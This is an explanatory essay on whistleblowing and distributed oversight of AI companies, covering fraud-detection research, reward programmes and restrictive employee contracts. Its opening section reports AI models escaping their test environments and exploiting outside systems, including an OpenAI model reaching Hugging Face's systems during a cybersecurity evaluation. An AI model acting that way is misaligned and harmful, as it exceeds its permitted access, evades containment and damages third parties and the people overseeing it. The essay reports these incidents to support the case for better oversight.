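# Whistleblowing and distributed oversight of AI companies

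## Why regulators fall behind AI companies, and who else can watch them

Whistleblowing is when someone who works or used to work inside an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger to a person who can act on it. It is one part of distributed oversight, in which many parties other than a central regulator scrutinise a company, each seeing part of what it does. For an AI company, those parties include its staff, its board, the outside organisations that test its models, campaign groups, academic researchers and journalists. They matter most where the regulator acts late, as it often does with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

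### Why the regulator arrives late

Regulators fall behind partly because they have nothing to inspect before a new model's release unless the company hands something over. During that time, engineers train the model, test it and use it for internal tasks, and things can already go wrong. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November there had been dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). An agency that begins its work on release day would have missed the start of all of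 them. When further breaches came to light in September, some involving government websites, the AI companies themselves disclosed them, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* says regulators also lack the technical expertise to follow development cycles of weeks and months. Fathom has a reason to stress this gap, because it wants private firms to do more of the oversight, but people who want the state to check companies' claims say much the same. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and twelve co-writers (2026) write that the frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. One of the report's contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another went to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project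 went to OpenAI. These moves are anecdotal and don't measure staffing, but they are what one would expect if agencies and companies were competing for the same small group of experts.

The third cause is the slow pace of rule-writing, as California shows. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill. In 2025 the state passed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The recommendations came out in November, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to take them to the legislature in January. Ideas that legislators approved in 2024 may therefore not become law until 2027, if at all. Meanwhile,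 in the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical became documented events.

Some of this delay comes from a hard choice rather than incompetence. Ziosi and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma", because officials may entrench bad rules if they write detailed ones early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. John Bailey concludes in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that governments should begin by making companies publish information, since the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Ramzanali and Lenhart are more critical of officials in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where shortcuts in code make later changes harder. They argue that American officials have spent decades stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology,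 never regulated the data and cloud markets that AI now depends on, and are adding more patches.

The lag also varies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, point out that Congress can move fast when it wants to and that the executive branch can move very quickly. They would not rely on the executive, though, because they find its present conduct capricious. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that an AI law that works only while the executive cooperates is more brittle than an arrangement with several independent overseers. Other watchers are therefore needed both because the regulator may be slow and because it may be able to act fast but unwilling to do so.

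### The binding rules in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier AI. Company heads signed an accord with the president in September, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likens the administration's current approach to licensing. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three frontier AI proposals are before Congress, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, and it gives insiders some legal protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The European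 Union goes further on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

Even California's law is meant to rely partly on oversight by people outside the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify whether a company follows its published framework. Enforcement will therefore have to start from media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group was arguing against the law as a national model, but its observation holds even for readers who would support one.

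### Five steps from a hidden problem to a remedy

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Near and Miceli. They defined it as "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employers control, made to someone who may be able to act on it.

The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so an engineer who reports a dangerous project to the board is blowing the whistle, but a chief executive who cancels it is not. The recipient can be inside or outside the organisation. Some earlier writers counted only public complaints, but Near and Miceli included internal ones, reasoning that going over a supervisor's head already challenges the chain of command. The practice need not be illegal, which matters a lot in AI because, as Sayidali and colleagues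 stress, many of the gravest risks do not yet involve breaking any law. An employee may therefore have a serious concern to report even when they cannot cite a violation.

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who spoke. To cover journalists, evaluators and agencies as well as employers, it helps to redraw the process as a chain of five steps:

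1. Someone notices the problem.
2. That person speaks.
3. The information reaches a recipient who could do something about it.
4. The recipient believes it.
5. The recipient acts.

Sayidali and colleagues suppose that an employee had seen the danger before the escape into Hugging Face's systems. To notice it, the employee would have needed access to the test set-up and enough skill to see the flaw. Warning the government would have meant risking their job, since it is unclear whether current US law would have protected them. They would also have had to find the right office in a country without a dedicated AI regulator. An official there would have had to judge a technical claim that the company might flatly deny, and would have needed some power to delay the test. Regulators' weaknesses therefore limit whistleblowing too, because having few technical staff makes it harder to believe a true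 report and missing rules make it harder to act on one.

A chain like this fails easily. If each step succeeds four times in five, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain succeeds 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. People are also less likely to take step two if they expect nothing to happen at step five. Near and Miceli cite a survey of US federal employees from around 1980 in which about 80% of respondents put the prospect that reporting would change something among their two most important motives, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. AI researchers with large shareholdings may weigh these motives differently, but there is no obvious reason why they should care less about being listened to.

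Outside watchers need the same five steps, though they start in different ways. An article in Just Security proposes "layered accountability", in which independent oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users act as counterweights to companies and the state. An academic lab might notice a flaw by experimenting on a released model, without an insider's help. It still has to publish, find a reader with some leverage and persuade that reader. The proposal is appealing, but whether such a mix of watchers catches many problems is an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from an older industry.

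### Who exposed corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposes fraud at large American companies. They began with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They discarded suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and some other weak or unsuitable cases, which left 216. For each case, they read around 800 news articles to identify the person or organization that first exposed the alleged fraud. The frauds remain alleged because the companies settled before any verdict.

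The company's own management or board revealed the problem in 64 of the 216 cases. The percentages below are shares of the remaining 152, which others exposed. The last column weights each case by the size of its fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
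| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government or self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The SEC, the regulator responsible for catching these frauds, was the first to expose 10 of the 152. The SEC and the auditors, who had a legal mandate to examine the books, together exposed 26, the same number as employees, who had no mandate. A country that relied only on its single best watcher would have learned of about one in six of these frauds. This somewhat overstates the loss from relying on one watcher, because the study credits only whoever came first, and a second watcher might have exposed the same fraud a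 month later. The count for short sellers is also partly inferred. Few of them announce themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them wherever bets against the company had risen abnormally in the three months before the news broke.

Under this coding rule, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* in the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, because the newspaper's reporting started the company's decline. The press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower, but her disclosures came later. Both contributed, at different stages.

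Employees do well at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while a short seller has to search for it in financial reports. But their willingness to speak varies a great deal with what the law offers. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41% of the cases to light, compared with 14% in all other industries. This gap seems more likely to come from the reward than from a difference in how much fraud employees notice.

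Rules also changed the auditors' share, which rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection Congress gave employees in the same period had any effect, which suggests that a ban on retaliation may not be enough by itself.

### How much stays hidden

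A study of exposed frauds cannot count the ones that nobody exposed or the ones that a board quietly stopped at an early stage. Thirteen years later, the same economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron, to estimate how many frauds such a study misses (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*).

In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke, all of these clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely, and journalists and short sellers searched them for fraud. Companies with other auditors faced far less scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so no manager in the sample could have improved their behavior in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

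The reasoning from there is short. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that frauds come to light at 3% of former Andersen clients and at 1% of other companies. If both groups had been cheating at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny caught one third as much as intense scrutiny did. Intense scrutiny presumably missed some cases too. One third is therefore the most that ordinary scrutiny can have caught. In symbols, with F for fraud:

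P(caught | F, ordinary scrutiny) ≤ P(F and caught, other companies) ÷ P(F and caught, Andersen clients)

The real estimates ran from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the measure of misconduct. The economists' preferred figure is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Dividing the number of detected frauds by 0.33 gives an estimated total, which implies that about 10% of large public companies (7% to 14%) commit alleged securities fraud in an average year.

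The one-third estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more crooked than other companies. If they were worse, more frauds would have surfaced among them for that reason alone, and the share of frauds normally detected would be higher than one third. The assumption is defensible even though Andersen audited Enron, but nobody can prove it. Earlier accounting research had found that Andersen's clients corrected their accounts no more often than comparable companies, and Andersen's own conviction, which was overturned on appeal, was for obstructing justice, not for bad auditing.

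The figure may not apply directly to AI. Concealed fraud differs from an overlooked safety problem, and AI companies have volunteered some embarrassing incidents, which fraudsters seldom do. But listed companies publish audited accounts, and analysts and short sellers make their living by finding flaws in them. Outsiders have no comparable records for an unreleased model. It would be optimistic to assume that the people watching AI companies today catch a larger share of problems than those watching corporate accounts did.

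### Why independence counts for more than numbers

If one watcher misses most problems, adding more can help, but how much depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose a journalist, a campaign group, an outside evaluator and a legislator's office each have a 20% chance of catching a given hidden problem at an AI company. If their chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Together they have about a 59% chance of catching it, compared with 20% for any one of them alone.

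Now suppose that all four depend on the company's staff being willing to talk, and that staff are willing 30% of the time. Each watcher still catches 20% of problems overall. For that to be so, each must succeed two times in three when staff do talk (0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2) and never when they don't. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is then

0.3 × (1 − (1/3)⁴) ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. The individual records are identical to those in the first case, and the joint result is half as good.

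Adding more watchers who rely on the same insiders barely helps. A fifth raises the share of problems caught from 29.6% to 29.9%, and even a hundred could not raise it above 30%, because in the other 70% of cases no insider talks. Two independent watchers would catch 36%. If the fifth watcher has a separate source of information, such as experiments on the released model, the total rises from 30% to about 44%. Making insiders more willing to talk also helps. If staff were willing to talk 60% of the time instead of 30%, the original four watchers would catch 59%, as many as four independent ones. Better protection for insiders can therefore help as much as a whole set of new watchdogs, provided that it makes people talk.

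It is often hard to see from outside whether watchdogs depend on one another. Dyck and colleagues concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others they credit, so a few of the separate rows in their table may share a source. Watchdogs may also depend on the same funding. According to Hashim and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had signed a public statement against Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". This is one critic's account of unnamed organisations. If it is accurate, counting those groups would greatly overstate how much independent scrutiny exists, because the same worry about funding could silence many of them at once.

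The arithmetic covers only whether someone catches a problem. After that, watchers do better when they rely on one another. A journalist's story can make an official take an employee's report seriously, and an evaluator's test can settle a dispute between an employee and a manager. Ideally, watchers gather information separately and then share it.

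## What an insider risks and gains by speaking

How many staff are willing to talk depends on what each of them expects to happen afterwards. The decision can be written as an inequality. An insider speaks when

p × V + R > q × L

| Term | Meaning | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the report changes something | A recipient with technical staff and the power to act |
| V | How much the insider cares about that change, in money | Mostly conscience, and how serious the danger looks |
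| R | Expected reward (the payment times the chance of getting it) | A reward programme |
| q | Chance of retaliation | Anonymous channels, enforceable bans on retaliation, inspections that don't depend on reports |
| L | Loss if retaliation comes | Back pay, protection for shares and visas, unemployment benefits |

In a hypothetical example, an engineer holds $2 million in shares and sees a 30% chance that the company will take them away if the engineer reports a danger. The expected loss is $600,000. The engineer would give up $1 million to see the danger fixed but thinks a report has only a 10% chance of achieving that, so reporting is worth $100,000 and the engineer stays silent. If a regulator acted on half of such reports, reporting would be worth $500,000, which is still too little. If a ban on retaliation also cut the risk from 30% to 15%, the expected loss would fall to $300,000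 and the engineer would report. The ban alone would not be enough, because reporting would still be worth only $100,000.

The formula simplifies how people decide and leaves out some things they care about. Colleagues may shun a whistleblower even if the employer doesn't retaliate, and staying silent can trouble someone too. But the formula still shows which policies can substitute for each other.

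*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases (the range reflects missing information). Speaking damaged the person's career in 43–57% and helped it in 17–30%. At least four of the 30 received death threats. These rates don't represent an ordinary employee's chances, because the sample contains famous cases in which the report eventually had an effect. It leaves out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem and people whose reports led to nothing.

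Beri and Baker also found a moral motive in at least 87% of the cases. The inequality may explain this. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so R was close to zero for most of the others, and only people who cared a great deal would have gone ahead. A new policy has to reach the colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet, and the motives of those who spoke reveal little about them.

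### Why acting only on reports exposes the people who make them

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) show in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that an authority that inspects a company only when an insider reports something can silence the insiders it relies on. Their model has an authority, a company that may be misbehaving, and a potential whistleblower who can see what the company does. The authority cannot verify the whistleblower's message, and the company can credibly threaten to retaliate if the authority steps in.

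In this example with invented numbers, one engineer knows about a hidden danger. An inspection would cost the company $10 million. Firing the engineer would cost it another $10 million in lost work, a lawsuit and the departure of angry colleagues.

1. The regulator inspects whenever the engineer reports and never otherwise. If inspectors turn up, the company knows who sent them.
2. The company warns the engineer that an inspection will mean dismissal. If the warning works, no inspectors come and the company never has to fire anyone. The threat is free and saves it $10 million.
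3. The regulator now changes its policy. It inspects 80% of the time after a report and 50% of the time without one. Even if the engineer stays silent, inspectors come half the time, and the company must then carry out its threat against someone who said nothing. On average, the policy of threatening costs it 0.5 × ($10 million + $10 million) = $10 million.
4. If the company makes no threat and the engineer reports, it expects to lose 0.8 × $10 million = $8 million. The threat no longer pays.

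More generally, if a is the chance of an inspection without a report, b the chance with one, D the cost of an inspection and K the cost of punishing the employee, the threat stops paying when

a × (D + K) > b × D

The new policy also gives the engineer some protection from being identified. If the company had thought there was a one in ten chance that the engineer would report, it would raise its estimate to only about 15% when inspectors arrived. Under the old policy, it would have been certain that the engineer had reported.

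This cover isn't enough by itself, though. As long as the threat stands, a report raises both the engineer's risk of dismissal and the chance of an inspection by 30 percentage points instead of 100. The policy works because it makes threats expensive for the company.

Inspections made without a report therefore do little when punishing an insider costs the company little. If sidelining the engineer cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the regulator would have to inspect about 73% of the time when it had received no report to make the threat unprofitable. A heavy fine for retaliation raises this cost, K, which makes a modest programme of routine inspections more effective.

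The drawback is that the regulator in the example makes many visits that nobody asked for and ignores a fifth of the reports it receives. It also can't treat an absence of complaints as a sign of safety, because successful intimidation would also prevent complaints.

The model fits AI companies well in one respect, because only a handful of people may know about a particular training run or test. If one of them complains and a regulator arrives with precise questions the next week, the questions effectively identify the source. Routine outside audits, such as the ones the White House's SI Force now expects, could make the source harder to identify if the auditors regularly examine what insiders might report.

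### Evidence that rewards work

Employees expose a high share of fraud in health care, where they can be paid under the law for reporting it. This suggests but does not establish that money encourages reporting, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. Other studies isolate the effect of money better.

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme, which Congress created after the financial crisis in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a person's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay that person between 10% and 30% of the money, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

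The law firm Phillips & Cohen reports that the SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, including about $98 million shared by two people. In 2025 it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips. Averaged over all tips, the awards came to about $10,200 per tip in 2024 and $2,200 in 2025. A well-documented tip is worth far more than this average, since most tips earn no award, but R is still much smaller than the headline awards.

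What an insider gains also depends on how hard the regulator pursues cases. The SEC's whistleblower awards more than doubled in fiscal year 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026), but the total money it obtained through enforcement fell to about $1.1 billion (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). Because awards come well after the tips that earn them, the enforcement total is probably a better guide for someone deciding whether to report today.

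It is difficult to test whether the SEC's whistleblower programme reduced fraud, because Dodd-Frank applied to almost all listed American companies at once. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state law to find a comparison group. Some states already paid people who exposed accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. The SEC's programme, which began in 2011, should therefore have changed less for these companies than for others.

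Berger and Lee measured fraud risk with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely they are to be misstated. The scores fell further at the companies that had not faced the state rewards, by up to 22%, according to the business school Chicago Booth. A lower score may not mean less fraud, because managers may learn to make their accounts look ordinary. But the improvement could be real, since Berger and Lee plausibly suggest that worried managers tighten their controls and correct problems before an employee can report them. If so, much of the benefit of a reward programme does not show up in the number of tips it receives.

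The False Claims Act is an American law that lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of what the government recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez‐Cavazos (2021), in *Cash‐for‐Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied what happened after some appeals courts made decisions that increased the potential payoff. People filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated the suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share. Both shares should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists.

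Dey and colleagues followed the careers of up to 1,168 whistleblowers and found that speaking up cost them income. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* puts the expected reward at about $140,000, which helps offset the loss. An earlier version of the research (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) concluded that whistleblowers seemed adequately compensated and suffered less than previous studies had suggested.

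AI researchers have more to lose. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, which makes $140,000 about three months' pay.

Rewards might also discourage people who would have reported a danger out of duty, because they may feel demeaned by payment or fear that others will see them as greedy. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested this in a laboratory experiment on law-breaking that benefits a firm but harms the public. They varied whether whistleblowers received money and whether they could expect social approval or disapproval. Rewards made people significantly more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken the influence of expected approval or disapproval.

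Laboratory experiments can't put a participant's career at stake, so this evidence bears on how motives combine but not on how many engineers would come forward. Beri and Baker, who favour rewards, acknowledge that the wider experimental evidence on whether rewards crowd out moral motives is conflicting. The risk of crowding out may be higher in AI safety than in accounting, since many of the people concerned chose the work for moral reasons.

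### Making job loss less costly

Policy can also reduce what an insider risks by speaking. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly without changing anything else about whistleblowing. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak internal controls and poor relations with their employees, where retaliation is more likely.

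An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that eliminated job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%. That is a substantial increase, but it also implies that fear of dismissal is only part of what keeps people quiet. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 47% of cases involved social pressure, at least 43% involved fear of retaliation, and at least 40% involved doubt that anyone would act on the report.

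This result may seem to conflict with the finding by Dyck and his co-writers that the legal protections of 2002 had no visible effect on how often employees exposed fraud. One explanation is that unemployment benefits are more certain. They arrive within weeks, whereas a legal protection helps only if the employee sues and wins, so a cautious employee will give it much less weight. Unemployment benefits would do almost nothing for an AI engineer with millions in shares, but the same reasoning favours remedies that arrive quickly and automatically.

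### False reports and bypassed managers

Whistleblower rewards are much less popular in Europe than in the United States. Around 2014, Britain's two main financial regulators issued a seven-page note against them. *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) replies that much of what opponents, including some important institutions, have written has no empirical support or contradicts independent research. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, a shorter review by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, calls the evidence on information, deterrence and administrative costs "rather encouraging".

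Nyreröd and Spagnolo are both parties to this dispute. In *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, Nyreröd recalls that Spagnolo, then Nyreröd's boss, was furious about the British note, which cited no research. Spagnolo also helped run the laboratory experiment described above, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos worked on both the False Claims Act study and the one on unemployment benefits. The favourable evidence therefore comes from fewer independent teams than the number of papers suggests, though it is still much better than a note without references.

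The first objection is that rewards attract false reports. They certainly attract many useless ones, since the SEC received about 24,980 tips in 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each per year. They argue that deterrence depends on how often false reports succeed. A company that expects fines however it behaves has less reason to follow the rules. If the office filters reports well, false ones mostly take up staff time.

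Filtering reports would be harder in AI. An SEC lawyer can often check an accusation against bank records, but an official who hears that a model behaved deceptively in an internal test needs access to the test and someone who can interpret it. An AI reward programme without that expertise could ignore good reports, which would lower p for everyone who might report later.

A second objection is that people will go to the regulator for money instead of telling a manager who could fix the problem quickly. Dey and colleagues found in 2019 that only half of the whistleblowers in the False Claims Act cases they studied had reported internally first, and that only 30% of the cases settled. Critics can fairly cite both figures. But whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many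 of those who avoided internal channels seem to have done so because the channels were bad.

Beri and Baker's sample also suggests that money isn't the main cause. Hardly anyone in it used a procedure that paid, yet exactly half also made their first report to an outsider. The two samples are too different to compare closely, but if rewards sent people outside, one would expect a gap between them. Programme rules can also make it easier to report internally first. The SEC lets employees who do so keep their place in the queue for a reward if they bring the information to the SEC within 120 days.

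### Why a share of California's fines would be a weak reward

California's SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers. It caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so if the state adopted the SEC's reward of 10 to 30 percent, a whistleblower would get between $100,000 and $300,000 from the largest possible fine for one violation. But the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so if California also copied that threshold, the whistleblower would get nothing from that fine.

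The loss could be far larger. The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $2 million. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI researcher, put about the same amount at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Such a sum is not extraordinary at these companies. Gitau and colleagues report that equity makes up 44–57% of the median Anthropic engineer's pay, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Over four years, that comes to between $1.0 million and $1.3 million, before any rise in the share price.

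For the engineer's decision, assume a 20% chance that a report ends in the maximum fine and that the state pays the top rate of 30%. Like the engineer's other probabilities, the 20% is illustrative.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss from retaliation (0.3 × $2 million) | $600,000 |
| Value of possibly fixing the danger (0.1 × $1 million) | $100,000 |
| Expected reward (0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million) | $60,000 |
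| Shortfall | $440,000 |

The reward closes about an eighth of the $500,000 gap, and raising the percentage would not close the rest. Beri and Baker point out that a reward must stay below the fine, because otherwise a company and a whistleblower could arrange a violation together and split the profit. Even a reward of 99% of the fine would have an expected value of only $198,000 here.

The fine itself has to be larger. At a 30% share and the same 20% chance of a fine, the engineer would break even if the fine were about $8.3 million. Fines for several violations at once could add up to that, but fines based on revenue would reach it more reliably. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1% of their worldwide revenue. If the same scale applied to safety violations, a company with $5 billion in revenue would face a fine of up to $50 million, and the engineer's expected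 reward would be up to $3 million. Beri and Baker reach a similar conclusion from economic theory. They find that the best reward rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose, and they expect both to be high in AI.

Even if fines were larger, an insider would earn a percentage reward only when someone had broken a law that carries a fine. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Rewarding an insider who revealed that a company had concealed an incident would be useful, but an insider who warned that a legal but reckless test was about to start would earn nothing. The reward would also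 tend to grow with the seriousness of the violation, which gives employees a reason to wait when an early warning would do the most good.

When a danger is not yet illegal, there is no fine to share with a whistleblower, so it makes more sense to reduce what the whistleblower loses. Gitau and colleagues suggest "accelerated vesting", in which shares an employee would have received later become theirs immediately. They compare the incentive to the SEC's rewards. Accelerated vesting has the advantage of growing automatically with the amount at stake, so a senior researcher with $10 million in unvested shares would be protected in the same proportion as a new hire.

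### Current proposals for AI rewards

None of the main proposals to protect AI whistleblowers appears to include a reward programme. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation to people who suffer retaliation. These remedies reduce the whistleblower's loss (L) but leave the reward (R) at zero. The bill also does not fine companies that retaliate. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) lists what advocates consider best practice, including revenue-based fines and explicit protection for equity, but not payment for information.

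The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill about computer chips, comes closest to rewarding AI whistleblowers. It would set aside 10–30% of the fines collected for export-control violations to fund rewards and run the programme, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki. People who are not US citizens could claim the rewards, which matters because the industry recruits and manufactures worldwide. The Act would help to catch smugglers, but it would not reward an employee who had evidence of a dangerous model.

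In October 2026 President Trump announced a much broader scheme, not specific to AI, for people who report fraud. Successful whistleblowers would receive 1% of the fraud they report, and Trump would decide who gets paid, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers*. An insider would struggle to estimate R under such a scheme. The SEC's minimum percentage is ten times as high, and the law requires the SEC to pay.

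Beri and Baker make the fullest case for rewarding whistleblowers in AI. They propose a dedicated whistleblower office that would pay a share of sanctions, starting from the SEC's 10–30% and going higher if the sanctions are too small to provide enough incentive. They would exclude or limit people such as auditors, who already have good reasons to report what they find. They also advise legislators to consider introducing the programme gradually, because the industry could use a very generous one as an argument against accepting audits.

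## Contracts that keep staff silent

A company can deter employees from speaking out long before there is anything to report, through the agreements they sign when they join, when they receive shares and when they leave.

### How the contracts work

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person from sharing information that the company has not made public. Staff usually sign one when they join, and it normally still binds them after they leave. Its scope depends on how it defines confidential information. If the definition includes everything a person learns at work, it covers failed safety tests as well as source code.

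A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if the criticism reveals no secret. A former employee could break such a clause by telling a newspaper that the company's published safety plan was weak.

Other clauses concern shares, which "vest" (become the employee's own) in stages. People who leave early normally lose their unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic over AI safety drew wide attention in September 2026, left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A clause that cancels vested shares, however, takes back pay the employee has already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told the news site Vox that threatening to do this was "egregious and unusual".

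Under a compulsory arbitration clause, an employee agrees in advance to bring any claim before a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration usually leaves no public file for a journalist or a colleague to find, so a whistleblower could win compensation while the danger that started the dispute stayed hidden. The losing side also has little chance of appeal. Employers argue that arbitration is quicker and cheaper than court, and for a simple pay claim it may be. Bills before Congress would ban such clauses for AI whistleblowers.

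### Why unlisted shares give the employer leverage

An engineer at Google can sell vested shares on the stock market, but one at an unlisted company usually has to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and controls. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. A company that decides who may take part in a tender offer can punish a critic by excluding them, without cancelling their shares.

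Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, is an example of someone who could not sell his shares, though nobody was punishing him. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. They made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he thought the price could fall by half.

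Suppose a company excludes a critic who holds $1.7 million in shares from its tender offers. The company could truthfully deny having taken anyone's equity, but the critic could still lose money. If there is an even chance that the price halves before the critic can sell, and otherwise it stays the same, the expected loss is 0.5 × $850,000, or $425,000.

Owning shares also discourages staff from criticising their company, even without a special clause, because a damaging disclosure may lower the shares' value. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

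### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used both threats. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision on cancelling equity dated from 2019. According to a Vox passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach.

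Vox found two cases in which OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to review them, the company refused. Another declined to sign and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then warned that people who did not sign could not take part in future share sales. Most departing employees gave in and signed.

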